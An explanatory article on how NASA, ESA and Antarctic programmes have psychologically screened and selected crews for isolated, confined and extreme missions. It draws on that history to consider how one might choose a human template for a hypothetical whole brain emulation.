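# Astronaut and polar crew selection as a precedent for choosing minds for extreme conditions

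## What are these crews chosen for, and what is an emulated mind?

Astronaut and polar crews are small groups of people chosen to live for months in places that are hard to reach and hard to leave. NASA picked its first seven astronauts in 1959. National Antarctic programmes have kept research stations running through the polar winter since the 1950s, and they also choose in advance who will stay. In both cases, selectors must use some days of tests and interviews to predict how a candidate will behave, perhaps years later, with the same few colleagues at every meal and no quick way home.

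Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would turn one person's brain into a computer model detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Anyone who could do it would first have to decide whose brain to use. The resulting mind might then run alone, or nearly alone, and think much faster than the people outside the computer. Space agencies and polar programmes have more than sixty years of experience with a similar problem, choosing people to live and work in isolation.

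### A winter at Concordia

Concordia is a French-Italian research station on the ice plateau of East Antarctica, 3,200 metres up, where the air is thin enough to leave everyone chronically short of oxygen. In summer, planes bring scientists and fresh food, and up to 80 people share the base. By February about twelve remain. According to the European Space Agency's *20 years in Antarctica* (2025), they include a cook, specialists in maintenance and glaciology, and a doctor from the agency. The doctor runs medical experiments on the crew, is also one of the subjects, and leads search and rescue.

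Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, followed one crew at a station that nobody can reach or leave from mid-February to mid-November. They report a mean winter temperature of −51 °C, with extremes near −80 °C. The Sun doesn't rise for about four months. The coast is 950 km away and the closest other station is 560 km away. Sebastian Walther, a psychiatrist who helped to start the study, points out in the University of Bern's *Lonely and suspicious* that the International Space Station is only 400 km from Earth.

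Two members of the crew that Cantisani and colleagues studied left for medical reasons after the first round of questionnaires, which was in the first month, while it was still summer. Two new people replaced them. A few months later, no plane could have taken the patients out or brought replacements in.

To "winter over" is to stay at an Antarctic station through the closed months, and such a stay is called a winter-over. The men of the *Belgica* expedition were the first to winter over, in 1898–99. Some winter crews are larger than Concordia's. In *On the Ice*, a review of research on American crews written around 2000, Palinkas counts 50 people in a recent winter at the South Pole and roughly 200 at McMurdo, a coastal station the size of a small town.

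### In orbit, and on the way to Mars

A stay on the International Space Station nominally lasts about six months, though recent crews have often stayed longer. Four astronauts launched on 1 October 2026 for a six-month mission, relieving four people who were finishing 237 days in orbit (CBS News, *SpaceX launches crew to space station*, 2026). A crew that launched in July expected to stay eight months (CBS News, *NASA astronaut and 2 cosmonauts blast off for an 8-month stay*, 2026).

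These crews have more contact with the outside world than Antarctic crews do. *Behavioral health and Performance* (Picano and Holland, 2024), a NASA briefing, describes a weekly video call with family, a phone that can dial any number on Earth, and a private talk with a psychiatrist or psychologist every two weeks. Cargo ships bring food and parcels from home. Crews can also leave early. In January 2026, one of four astronauts developed a serious health problem and all four came home, in NASA's first medical evacuation in 65 years of human spaceflight (AP, *SpaceX Crew Launch*, 2026). Three people stayed behind to run the station, and NASA paused spacewalks until a new crew arrived the next month.

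A Mars mission would remove most of this. NASA expects the trip to take roughly three years, with about six months of travel each way and up to two years on the surface. Once the crew left for Mars, they couldn't turn back and no cargo ship would follow. A radio message would take up to 20 minutes to arrive, so the crew could wait 40 minutes for an answer even if mission control replied at once. On the space station the delay is a few seconds at most.

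Crew autonomy is how far a crew decides its own actions without direction from mission control or headquarters. The three settings differ in the help that can reach the crew. A space station crew can get advice immediately and return to Earth within hours. A Concordia crew can get advice all year, since scientists in Europe stay in touch with its doctor, but nobody can come to help until November. On Mars, nobody would come to help, and advice would arrive late, possibly too late for an emergency.

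A mission's length matters as well as its distance. *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements Due to Inadequate Cooperation, Coordination* (Landon, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022), a NASA evidence review, mentions a belief among experienced flyers that you can get along with anyone for two weeks, the length of many Space Shuttle flights. On this view, crew members on very long missions have to suit each other unusually well.

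### ICE environments and imitations of them

Researchers call the places where these crews work ICE environments, short for isolated, confined and extreme. Isolation separates a crew from everyone outside, while confinement leaves its members too little distance from one another. Palinkas studied both during fieldwork at McMurdo and the South Pole in 1988 and 1989. People there complained about constant gossip and the lack of privacy, and they spent as much as 60% of their leisure time alone in their rooms. The fire crew at McMurdo lived and worked in a single building six days a week.

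The extreme conditions are cold, darkness, altitude and, in space, radiation and weightlessness. Winter crews told researchers that isolation and confinement were harder to live with. An emulated mind is software, so cold couldn't injure it, but it could be isolated, and it could be confined to whatever surroundings its operators had built.

Few people fly in space, so much of the research on long missions comes from analogue missions, which imitate space missions in a sealed habitat or remote station on Earth. In NASA's latest, four volunteers entered a 3D-printed habitat of about 1,700 square feet (158 square metres) in Houston on 19 October 2025. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes them coming out after 378 days without windows or real-time calls to their families.

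However realistic a simulated mission is, a volunteer who falls badly ill in Houston can be taken out of the habitat. Cantisani and colleagues make this point about simulated missions in general and add that most last only two weeks to three months. The 378-day mission was much longer, but its crew could still be taken out in an emergency. Landon and colleagues label simulators "isolated, confined, controlled" and keep "extreme" for places like Antarctic stations. A winter at Concordia is therefore one of the best analogues available, since the danger is real and nobody can end it early.

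### Choosing people, and checking the choice

Astronaut and polar crew selection has two parts. Select-out means rejecting candidates who have, or are at high risk of, a disqualifying condition, mainly a psychiatric one. Select-in means choosing among healthy candidates for positive traits and skills that suit the mission. *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability*, a presentation on astronaut selection, discusses how psychiatric screening and suitability assessment collect different kinds of information and raise different legal and ethical issues.

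Select-out alone can't choose a crew. *Behavioral Components of NASA's 2017 Astronaut Selection* (Beven, Holland and colleagues, 2018) puts the historical rate of psychiatric disqualification at 2%. In 2017 NASA had 50 finalists for 12 places. If the 2% applies to finalists, psychiatric screening would have removed about one of them, and NASA would still have had to turn down about 37 people with nothing psychiatrically wrong with them. Technical skill and experience decide some of those rejections, but Picano and Holland argue that some healthy candidates are still "unsuited" because they would put the crew's cohesion, its safety or the mission at risk. One example might be a brilliant engineer who has no disorder but cannot stand being corrected.

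To find out whether a test for such traits works, researchers need a criterion, a measure of later performance to compare with the scores. Palinkas describes a typical criterion from Antarctica, used for 657 men who wintered at eight stations between 1963 and 1974. Fellow crew members and supervisors rated each man on qualities such as task ability and social compatibility, and researchers could then compare the ratings with his answers at screening.

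Predictive validity is how strongly the score at selection correlates with the criterion measured later. The correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing the score gives you no help in guessing performance along a straight line. At 1, it tells you performance exactly. Results in personnel selection usually fall well short of 1, so it's worth being concrete about what a middling value such as 0.3 means. (It does not mean that the test is right 30% of the time.)

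Suppose that scores and later performance both follow bell curves, with the usual straight-line relation between them, and that *r* is 0.3.

- Take two candidates at random. The one with the higher score will turn out to be the better performer about 60% of the time. A coin toss would manage 50%. (The exact chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.)
- Now take one outstanding candidate, whose score is two standard deviations above the average, roughly the top 2%. The best guess for that person's performance is *r* times the score, so 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average. That beats about 73% of the pool, which is good but a long way from the top 2%.
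- The best guess can also be wrong by a lot. About one in four candidates with that outstanding score would go on to perform below the average of the pool.

Equivalently, the test accounts for *r*², here 9%, of the variation in performance, and the other 91% comes from things the test did not pick up. Such a test is still useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because a small edge on each hire adds up. Luck has much less chance to even out across four people chosen for Mars, and no chance when only one person is chosen for emulation.

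### Turning a person into software

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) describes the basic goal of whole brain emulation in *Everything and More* as a software model of someone's mind that engineers could store and run on new hardware, recreating something that functions as the original brain did. The idea appeals to its advocates because engineers would only need to understand the brain's parts, such as neurons, and how they affect each other, and then reproduce that arrangement, without understanding the brain as a whole.

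An emulation's template is the person whose brain was scanned to make it. A copy is any one running instance of the resulting software, and one template could in principle have many copies. The speed-up is how many times faster than a living brain the emulation runs. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, which is outside time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 100, one hour outside is a little over four days for the emulation.

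Mandelbaum is sceptical that emulation will work, at least by the route its advocates usually describe. That route relies on the connectome, the wiring diagram of all the connections between neurons. If personality, intelligence or conscious experience also depend on finer chemical detail, the wiring diagram would leave them out. There is little point in choosing a template for calmness and cooperativeness if the scan loses those traits, so any argument for careful selection has to assume that emulation preserves character. This is a weaker assumption than that the emulation is the same person as the template. Mandelbaum also separates these questions, and allows that emulation could produce intelligence without preserving anyone's identity.

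He also considers whether a mind needs a body and surroundings to function, and concludes that such a need would be a small obstacle to emulation. Anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably supply substitutes for senses and movement and some objects to interact with. If so, an emulation's operators would build its surroundings, and its isolation would be partly their decision, whereas a Mars crew is isolated by the planet's distance from Earth.

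### Why compare the two

In both cases, a few people are chosen in advance for a place where others can't easily step in. At Concordia the obstacle is the weather, and on the way to Mars it would be distance. For a fast emulation it would be the slowness of everyone else, since a reply sent within the hour might seem to the emulation to take days. More depends on the initial choice when outsiders can do little afterwards. Picano and Holland call selection the most important measure NASA has against behavioural problems in flight, even for crews who can still contact Earth.

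Selection doesn't prevent every problem, though. Everyone in the Concordia crew that Cantisani and colleagues followed had passed medical and psychological screening, but loneliness and conflict still rose over the winter.

No published work appears to compare these crews with emulated minds in full. The claims about crews below rest on studies, some of them small. Applying those claims to emulated minds is mostly inference, and it could fail in some obvious ways. The operators of an emulation might be able to pause it in the middle of a bad week or restart it from a version saved before the trouble began, which nobody can do with an astronaut. A crew at Concordia knows that a plane will come in November, but an emulation might not know when its conditions will end.

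## How did astronaut screening move beyond ruling out mental illness?

In 1959, NASA screened its first astronaut candidates for both mental illness and psychological suitability. Its screening in the 1970s and early 1980s was far less thorough and looked only for illness. NASA began assessing suitability again when it started planning for months-long stays in orbit.

### Thirty-two test pilots

Project Mercury sent American astronauts into space one at a time between 1961 and 1963. Its planners considered balloonists, submariners, mountain climbers and Antarctic explorers, but in December 1958 the White House limited the choice to military test pilots. *Space Medicine in Project Mercury* (Link, 1965) reports that 69 of the 110 pilots who met the basic requirements came to Washington for briefings, and that more than three-quarters of those NASA asked to volunteer agreed.

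George Ruff and Edwin Levy, the two Air Force psychiatrists who examined the volunteers, wrote that one might expect "strong intimations of psychopathology" in people who volunteer to be fired into orbit, according to Mind Hacks' *The rise and fall of space madness* (2011). They interviewed the men, and each wrote down his conclusions before they compared notes and reported to the selection committee.

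NASA then sent 32 men to a clinic in New Mexico for a week of medical examinations, and on to an Air Force laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. There they interpreted ink blots, made up stories about pictures, drew a person, completed unfinished sentences and answered a 566-item questionnaire about themselves. They also rated one another, wrote answers to the question "Who am I?" and said whom they would send on the mission if they couldn't go. Albert Harrison and Edna Fiedler's chapter in Vakoch's *Psychology of Space Exploration* (2011) recounts that one man complained that nothing was sacred any more, and the others agreed. Another dozen tests measured intelligence and aptitudes such as mathematical reasoning and spatial memory.

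The laboratory also put the men under physical stress. They plunged their feet into ice water, sat for two hours in a chamber at 130 °F (54 °C), spent an hour in a pressure suit at a simulated 65,000 feet, and worked a panel of 12 signals, each requiring a different response. In the test closest to isolation, each man sat for three hours in a dark, soundproof room so that the examiners could see how he coped without outside stimulation.

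Since all the candidates were working test pilots, nobody expected the doctors to disqualify many of them. According to *Medical Support of Man in Space*, a NASA paper, the doctors compared the men with one another and gave a ranking to the board that chose the seven astronauts. So Mercury used its tests partly to select in the strongest candidates. The qualities it wanted included motivation, tolerance for stress, emotional maturity and the ability to work with others, although each man would fly alone. The astronauts would also have little occasion to live with others in space. The National Academies' *The Evolution of the U.S. Astronaut Program* reproduces a 1960 passage in which Robert Voas, one of the project's psychologists, expected each astronaut to spend no more than four or five hours in the capsule over three years.

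In *Psychiatric Research in Space Medicine*, published in March while the testing in Dayton was still going on, the examiners Ruff and Levy (1959) predicted that spaceflight should impose no intolerable stress on carefully selected and trained crews, because people had already overcome comparable emotional hazards on Earth. They thought the best qualification for a crew member was "a sound ego", which in the psychiatry of the time meant a firm grip on reality and on one's own impulses. Early experiments on isolation suggested that people adapt to a drastic change of environment by giving their experience a meaningful structure, so Ruff and Levy also argued that a spacecraft would have to offer meaning and variety to the senses, or perception and thought could become disorganised. Anyone designing surroundings for an isolated emulation would have to consider whether they offer enough of both.

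A December 1962 news report, reprinted by Real Time 1960s as *Psychiatrist NASA astronauts largely free of self doubt*, summarises what Ruff and the psychologist Sheldon Korchin had found after more than three years of tests. The astronauts were individualists with strong egos and great confidence in their own competence. They felt fear but kept it out of their work, and they performed best when the stress was greatest. These traits were far from the psychopathology that people had feared. They were also roughly what you'd expect in men who had survived careers as test pilots and whom NASA had picked for their resistance to stress, so the findings are weak evidence of which tests had been useful.

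The Air Force laboratory had a plan for finding out which tests predicted performance. Ideally, every candidate who took the tests would fly. Investigators would grade each one's performance, work out which test results correlated with the grades, and use only those tests on the next group. Mercury's schedule left no time for this. The programme took seven of 32 men, so nobody could learn how the other 25 would have performed.

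### From thirty hours to two

After five Mercury flights without any serious lapse in performance, NASA officials decided they could drop the exhaustive testing. By the end of 1962 the agency had also barred researchers from collecting data on how astronauts did their jobs. The successful flights didn't show that the testing was unnecessary, since the men who flew had all passed it. The tests might have selected them well, or any experienced test pilot might have done just as well.

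*Psychiatric diagnoses in a group of astronaut applicants* (Santy, Faulk and Holland, 1991) reports that the psychiatric evaluation shrank from 30 hours in 1959 to a two-hour interview by 1987, with each examiner deciding what to ask and in what order. In 1983 two specialists in Air Force selection wrote that choosing astronauts involved no psychological testing. Two psychiatrists saw each candidate separately and looked for neuroses, personality disorders, fear of flying, disabling phobias, substance abuse and the use of psychiatric drugs.

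The evaluation had become shorter and its purpose narrower. Examiners no longer compared candidates with one another and only checked that each met a minimum standard. That standard was vague, since the two psychiatrists had no shared criteria, worked separately and kept few records.

Patricia Santy, a psychiatrist and NASA flight surgeon, later went through the results. She found that one of the two psychiatrists whom NASA used between 1977 and 1985 had disqualified 40.7% of the women he saw and 7.5% of the men. These were the years in which NASA first admitted women to the astronaut corps. Perhaps he had reasons in each case, but he left no documentation, so nobody can check. Harrison and Fiedler are careful to say that this doesn't show that the psychiatrists did a poor job, since no validation study exists either way. That seems too generous to a procedure in which one examiner could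 reject women at more than five times the rate of men without having to write down why. (The figures also sit oddly with the historical disqualification rate of 2% that Beven and colleagues give. Presumably that rate counts something else, such as final decisions by the agency.)

As early as the 1960s, the paper *A Psychiatric "Back-Up" System for Selection of Space Crews* called psychiatric selection "fraught with imperfections and inadequacies." It accepted that a single examination before training would miss things, and proposed that psychiatrists also monitor crews during training. They would work mainly through flight surgeons, the doctors whom crews already saw, and have little direct contact with the crews.

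### A standard interview

In 1988 NASA set up a laboratory for the behavioural sciences, with Santy as director and the psychologist Al Holland as her deputy. A working group rewrote the agency's psychiatric standards around the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The manual lists the criteria for each disorder and how many of them a person must meet, so two examiners who hear the same answers should agree on a diagnosis more often than if they relied on their own impressions.

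*Results of the psychiatric, select-out evaluation of US astronaut applications* (Faulk, Santy and colleagues, 1992) describes the three-part interview that NASA based on the manual.

- The first was unstructured and collected the applicant's biography and history.
- Next, the examiner worked through a standard schedule of questions about mood disorders over the person's whole life, which NASA had extended to cover every disqualifying disorder on the DSM's "Axis I". These are clinical conditions such as depression, phobias and alcohol dependence.
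- A second schedule, also adapted, looked for "Axis II" conditions, chiefly personality disorders, which are lasting patterns of behaviour that cause trouble for the person or for others.

Santy and colleagues gave the standardised interview to 117 applicants during one selection round, and nine (7.7%) met the criteria for a diagnosis. Faulk and colleagues reported on 106 applicants who had already passed an initial screening, and nine (8.5%) met the criteria. The groups are too small to show a real difference between the two percentages.

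A diagnosis did not automatically end an application. Both counts include "V-codes", the manual's label for problems that deserve attention but aren't mental disorders, such as a troubled marriage. In the study of 106, only two of the disorders the interviewers found were disqualifying under NASA's standards. If they belonged to two different applicants, the interview would have removed about 1.9% of the group, close to the historical 2%.

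Applicants who badly want to fly have a strong reason to hide their symptoms. Faulk and colleagues tried to check for this by counting "near" diagnoses, where an applicant met at least half of the listed criteria for a disorder. They reasoned that applicants who hid everything would produce no near diagnoses, so finding some would show that the interviewers had overcome this reluctance. They concluded that the interview was effective. But the check shows only that applicants admitted to some symptoms, and an applicant could report a few harmless ones while leaving out the one that mattered. Comparing the interviews with medical records or relatives' accounts would have been a stronger test.

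Still, the standardised interview was a clear improvement, because every applicant was asked the same questions and others could examine the record. But it couldn't help selectors choose among the 108 people in the first study who had no diagnosis.

### Months instead of days

For most of the Shuttle era this limitation seemed tolerable, because missions were short. *Safe Passage* (Ball and Evans, 2001), an Institute of Medicine report on astronaut health, gives figures from medical debriefings after 89 Shuttle flights. Crew members reported 34 behavioural symptoms over 4,442.8 person-days, most often anxiety and annoyance. That is 0.11 symptoms per person on a two-week flight, so a crew of seven would usually report one or none.

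At the same rate, a person who stayed for six months would report about 1.4 symptoms, although it is a big assumption that the rate would stay constant. All of these people had passed psychiatric screening, and annoyance is not a mental illness, but an annoyed colleague is a more serious problem when the crew has five months left to live together.

Between 1995 and 1998, seven American astronauts each spent more than 90 days on the Russian space station Mir. NASA chose them from its existing corps without a new selection. Jerry Linenger, who spent nearly five months aboard, wrote afterwards that he was "astounded" at how far he had underestimated the strain of being cut off from the world, although he had done all he could to prepare. He felt isolated, and alienated from his two Russian crewmates. Other Americans on Mir also described loneliness and friction.

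*Safe Passage* is rightly cautious about such accounts. Most people who have flown in space have published nothing about their mood, so a memoir may well be untypical. NASA's medical records for its seven astronauts on Mir contain only two psychiatric events. At the rate of symptoms reported on the Shuttle, seven people staying at least 90 days each would have reported about five. Perhaps experienced astronauts coped better, or perhaps the doctors on the two programmes counted different things. *Safe Passage* adds that experienced astronauts are reluctant to report symptoms to NASA's doctors.

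The idea of selecting for suitability can't have come from Mir either, since the working group of the late 1980s had already recommended it. In an extract that Dalitsch (2016) reprints in *This Month in Aerospace Medicine History*, Santy and colleagues argued in 1991 that a space station, a lunar base or a trip to Mars would require "reliable, valid, and fair" procedures for both selecting out and selecting in. Mir gave American astronauts experience of long missions. The Soviet programme had run such missions since the 1970s, and by the mid-1980s the head of Soviet space medicine had concluded that the limits on living in space were psychological rather than medical. Harrison and Fiedler argue that NASA's managers took such issues seriously only once their own astronauts started talking about them. With the International Space Station about to open, stays of several months would soon be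 routine.

### Two phases and ten factors

By the end of the 1990s, NASA had divided psychological selection into two phases. The select-out phase was a psychiatric screen that immediately eliminated any candidate who didn't meet its baseline. *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability* describes the select-in phase, in which assessors rated each remaining candidate on ten factors that NASA considered critical for short and long missions. Holland (2000), in *Forty Years of Psychological and Psychiatric Selection of NASA Astronauts*, presents this as a change in the selection criteria. NASA had set psychological requirements for astronauts as early as 1958, but for many years it had screened only for psychopathology.

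To choose factors sensibly, selectors need a job analysis, a systematic study of what the work demands. Laura Galarza, an industrial psychologist, and Holland did one in *Critical Astronaut Proficiencies Required for Long-Duration Space Flight* (1999). They drew up questionnaires from research and from experience in space and in similar settings on Earth, then asked experts in long missions to rate how critical each non-technical demand and skill was. The importance of some skills differed between long and short missions, and teamwork and group-living skills became more important as missions lengthened.

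NASA had already used a study of the job to select astronauts for Project Mercury. Link records that Mercury's planners began with a "duties analysis" of what an astronaut would have to do, then worked out the qualifications. The psychiatrists who interviewed candidates in the late 1970s and early 1980s relied instead on their own ideas of what an astronaut should be like, so the later job analysis revived an older method and applied it to long missions. *Psychological Selection of NASA Astronauts for International Space Station Missions* (Galarza, 1999) lists the qualities a station crew would need as effective teamwork, leadership, group living and self-management, the ability to keep one's own mood and work in order. Mercury pilots flew alone and had little need for most of these.

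Not every quality that experts rated highly for astronauts would suit an emulation. They valued group living because astronauts share a small space with colleagues, but a mind that ran alone would have none. A selector who wanted a template for solitary work could still ask experts what the job demands, as astronaut selectors did, but would have trouble finding people with expertise in that kind of work.

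Galarza and Holland then redesigned the tests to measure the critical skills on the list. *Selecting Astronauts for Long-Duration Space Missions* (1999) describes new personality tests, a structured interview, and a "biodata" questionnaire, which asks about a person's past experiences and behaviour on the theory that people tend to keep behaving as they have in the past. Scores on several of the personality and biodata measures were related to the ratings experts and interviewers gave candidates on those skills.

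This evidence shows only that the questionnaire results agreed with other judgements about the same people. Testing whether those people later lived well with a crew would have required ratings of astronauts at work, which NASA did not allow researchers to collect.

It is also unclear how much the new phase affected who became an astronaut. *Safe Passage* describes the practice around 2000 as a detailed psychiatric interview followed by questionnaires, personality scales and a computerised cognitive test. As far as its committee could tell, NASA used the data only to reject people. The Astronaut Selection Board decided whom to select in, and the committee couldn't establish how far the board considered the test results. NASA may therefore have assessed candidates in two phases but chosen among them much as before.

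### Medical secrets and job ratings

The phases also differ in what selectors may do with the information. *Screening for Psychopathology Versus Selecting for Suitability* lists differences in data collection, storage, the applicable federal statutes and staff training.

American employment law explains much of this. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, whose employment rules Congress extended to federal agencies, restricts when an employer may require a medical examination and requires the results to be kept confidential and separate from ordinary personnel records. A psychological test designed to detect a disorder counts as a medical examination, but a test of teamwork or leadership generally doesn't. If a teamwork or leadership test screens out a disproportionate share of women or of an ethnic group, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires the employer to show that the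 test is relevant to the job. The job analysis by Galarza and Holland was therefore useful as a legal defence as well as a scientific tool.

Screening for mental illness and rating candidates for group living differ ethically because of who needs to see the results. A psychiatrist may hear about an old depression or a parent's alcoholism, but the selection board needs to know only whether the candidate passed. A rating for group living is useless unless the board sees it. Mercury's planners had already worried about where medical findings would end up, so they had a private clinic examine the pilots. They kept the results out of the pilots' military records unless a man asked otherwise, so that fainting in a centrifuge couldn't end his flying career.

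Candidates may conceal symptoms in a psychiatric interview, but in a suitability test they're more likely to give the answers they think the agency wants. NASA keeps the content of its tests and interviews secret to prevent coaching. After selection, many astronauts hesitate to take part in psychological research because they fear that something they reveal could ground them, so NASA psychologists who counsel astronauts can't also use them as research subjects.

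The separation is hardest to maintain for people who fall just short of a diagnosis. An applicant who meets half of the criteria for paranoid personality disorder has no disorder under the DSM, so he passes the medical screen, but few people would want to spend a winter or a flight to Mars with him. If the psychiatrist says nothing, the board may choose him without knowing about these traits. But a warning to the board would turn something he disclosed in a medical interview into a rating of his fitness for the job.

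## What do space agencies look for today?

NASA rates applicants' suitability for spaceflight separately from any diagnosis, so it can account for problems that fall just short of one. In its 2017 selection, as Beven and colleagues describe, a psychologist and a psychiatrist interviewed each finalist together for three and a half hours, covering both the diagnostic criteria and the skills an astronaut needs. They then agreed on any diagnosis and on a suitability rating. NASA's psychiatrists presented the case to a medical board, and its psychologists discussed the rating with the board that chooses astronauts. An applicant with no diagnosis whose suspicion of others would make him a difficult crewmate could get a low rating without the selection board hearing what he had told the psychiatrist.

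### From 8,000 applicants to ten

More than 8,000 people applied for NASA's latest astronaut class before applications closed on 16 April 2024. In September 2025, NASA (2025) introduced the ten it had chosen, including several test pilots, a geologist and a doctor.

Most applicants are rejected before any psychological testing. In NASA's 2017 astronaut selection, 18,357 people applied, 11,886 met the basic requirements, and reviewers judged 439 highly qualified. NASA brought 120 to the first round of tests and 50 to the second, and chose 12. Because more than 99% of applicants had been eliminated before the first round, the psychological tests could only choose among people with outstanding careers.

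The 2025 class went through two rounds as well. KBR, a contractor that helps run the tests at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, describes them in *HHPC Teams Join Forces to Execute the Selection Process for the Next* (2025). In the first round, a cohort of 12 arrived every Monday and Thursday for five weeks, for a total of 120 people. Clinic staff used hearing tests, bone density measurements and scans to look for disqualifying medical conditions. Each week's 24 applicants took psychological tests and spent one day on interviews with psychologists and psychiatrists. Psychologists also joined the selection board's interviews.

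In 2017 the psychological tests took about six hours and covered personality, reasoning and "situational judgement", in which applicants say how they would handle a described situation. Examiners compared the answers with those of the general population, other applicants and serving astronauts. They used the results mainly to decide what to ask in the interview.

Forty applicants reached the second round in 2025, according to KBR's *Biomedical & Environmental Research Department Manager's Choice Awards*. Some tests were unrelated to character, such as body measurements, which matter because spacecraft and spacesuits fit only a certain range of sizes. The behavioural tests were mostly exercises, which applicants did alone in a mock-up of the space station and in teams outdoors. Fitness specialists also ran group workouts that pushed applicants to physical and mental exhaustion while astronauts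 from the selection board watched how they behaved.

The exercises are meant to produce behaviour that an applicant would be unlikely to describe in an interview. Picano and Holland list some of the things that have counted against past finalists, who had already ranked above thousands of other applicants on paper. One had to lead in every situation and turned hostile when frustrated. Another talked constantly. A third shook under time pressure, and a fourth became so absorbed in detail when stressed that the whole task slowed down.

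In 2017 the psychologists rated applicants on six broad skills:

- self-regulation
- resilience
- teamwork
- small group living
- operational problem-solving
- leadership and followership, meaning the ability to lead when necessary and to follow when someone else is leading

They assessed each skill by several methods and with several observers. Applicants also rated one another, as the Mercury candidates had done in 1959.

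NASA added formal simulations to its selection process in 2013. Picano and Holland argue for them by reporting that, over two selection cycles, assessors judged 15 finalists to be low in suitability, and the preliminary structured interviews had not flagged nine of them. This is good evidence that the simulations change assessors' minds, but weaker evidence that the new judgments were right, because the low ratings came partly from the simulations themselves and no one found out how those nine people would have behaved in space.

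The psychologists and psychiatrists discuss each finalist as a group until they agree on a rating from 1 to 5. The rating is only advice to the Astronaut Selection Board, but the board does seem to take it. Among the 91 people whom NASA selected between 1998 and 2021, none of those chosen since 2004 had a low rating, and in each of the last four rounds at least 75% had a high one. (Some of this agreement may come from the board independently liking the same people, which is likely when psychologists and board members watch the same interviews.)

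### Eighteen competencies and four missions

The 2017 list of skills came from a new job analysis. NASA's previous list, made in 1996 and updated in 2003, described work on the Shuttle and the space station. In 2014 the agency wanted to know whether that list would also suit longer and more distant missions.

In *Identifying the "Right Stuff"*, Barrett, Holland and Vessey report that a panel of veteran astronauts named the characteristics that each of four types of mission would require. The researchers then interviewed 26 people for about an hour and a half each: 21 astronauts who had lived on the space station, two who had flown on the Shuttle, and three behavioural specialists who had supported long missions. From these interviews they drew up a list of 18 competencies. They sent a survey to 28 experts, including the interviewees, and 15 completed it. The respondents scored each competency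 from 0 to 100 for each type of mission, and indicated whether an astronaut needed it when hired or could learn it on the job.

Two of the mission types were space station stays of up to 6 and up to 12 months, with a crew of six and almost no delay in talking to Earth. The other two were deep-space voyages in a smaller vehicle. One would last up to 12 months, with a crew of four and a delay of 8 to 10 minutes each way. The other, which includes a trip to Mars, would last up to 36 months, with a crew of four to six and a delay of 10 to 20 minutes. The table gives rounded average scores for seven of the competencies, with each one's rank among the 18 in brackets.

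| Competency | Station, 6 months | Station, 12 months | Deep space, 12 months | Mars-type, up to 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group living | 71 (13th) | 79 (6th) | 92 (2nd) | 94 (3rd) |
| Working autonomously | 69 (15th) | 70 (16th) | 89 (6th) | 90 (8th) |
| Emotional independence | 60 (18th) | 66 (18th) | 81 (15th) | 86 (11th) |
| Self-care | 79 (4th) | 83 (2nd) | 94 (1st) | 95 (1st) |
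| Technical skill | 76 (7th) | 74 (13th) | 90 (5th) | 94 (2nd) |
| Teamwork | 82 (1st) | 83 (1st) | 91 (3rd) | 92 (6th) |
| Situational followership | 79 (6th) | 79 (7th) | 82 (14th) | 83 (15th) |

Every competency scored higher for the Mars-type mission than for six months on the station, by about 14 points on average. Emotional independence rose most (26 points), followed by small group living (23) and working autonomously (20). Teamwork rose nine points but fell from first place to sixth because other competencies rose more.

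The scores are better evidence than the ranks. In the Mars column, less than a fifth of a point separates second place from third, and with only 15 raters, one person changing their mind could swap them. A rise of 20 points or more is much harder to explain by chance.

The middle two missions both last up to 12 months, so comparing them shows what changes when a mission gets more isolated but not longer. Autonomous working gained only one point when the station stay doubled, but 19 when the crew left Earth orbit. Small group living gained eight points from the longer stay and another 13 from the move to deep space. So the experts seem to have thought that time and isolation both make it harder to live with other people, while the need to work without direction comes almost entirely from being far from help. The vehicle and the crew also get smaller in deep space, and the survey cannot separate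 their effects from those of distance and delay.

Nobody has flown either of the deep-space missions in the survey, so their scores are informed guesses by people who know shorter missions well. If the guesses are roughly right, emotional independence and autonomous working would presumably matter at least as much for someone whose emulation would run alone as for a crew on the way to Mars, while small group living would matter only if the emulation had company.

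### What NASA can teach

Landon and colleagues report that the experts thought astronauts most needed to have five competencies when hired: sociability, adaptability, motivation, communication and teamwork. The five most important for a Mars-type mission are self-care, technical skill, small group living, judgement and motivation, so only motivation is on both lists.

A skill can be vital to a mission but not on the first day of work, if the agency has years to teach it. NASA's courses for new astronauts cover self-care, group living, conflict management and handling stress, which suggests it considers these skills teachable. Sociability is probably harder to teach to someone in their late thirties. NASA also teaches teamwork, but the experts still wanted new hires to have a minimum level of it.

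NASA trains astronauts in group living, but it also selects for it. Group living was one of the six skills on which psychologists rated finalists in 2017, and the agency has since agreed with its partners that selectors should assess it. *Behavioral Markers to Assess During Selection for Active and Non-Active Astronauts* (Baxley and Picano, 2024) describes a working group with members from NASA and the European, Canadian and Japanese space agencies. Each agency rated a list of behaviours as required, desired or not required at selection, and the group discussed the differences until it reached consensus. It concluded that stress management, teamwork and small group living, cross-cultural skills, followership and everyday decision-making are important for anyone who flies, for any length of time. It judged that conflict management and situational awareness matter more on longer flights, and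 that leadership matters mainly for crew members who operate the spacecraft.

NASA also applies its standards to private astronauts, who may be wealthy tourists or people flying for another government. A company that sends someone to the station must give them a psychiatric evaluation, psychological tests, a structured interview and at least two team exercises. For companies that plan their own space stations, Picano and Holland suggest requirements that increase with the length of the stay. A passenger with no critical tasks would need only a psychiatric screen and a suitability interview for a stay of up to 14 days. For longer stays, they consider an interview alone insufficient because it relies on what applicants report about themselves. For stays of more than 30 days, they recommend the full assessment.

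### Group tasks, a week indoors and the Russian chamber

The European Space Agency (ESA) combined questionnaires and interviews with group tasks in its 2008–09 selection. According to Landon and colleagues, the assessors looked for qualities including intercultural skills, suitability for group work and flexibility in moving between leading and following. ESA used tests much earlier in the process than NASA does. It eliminated 710 candidates with basic aptitude tests and another 146 with group tasks and interviews before choosing six. ESA therefore tested at least seven times as many people as the 120 who reach NASA's first round.

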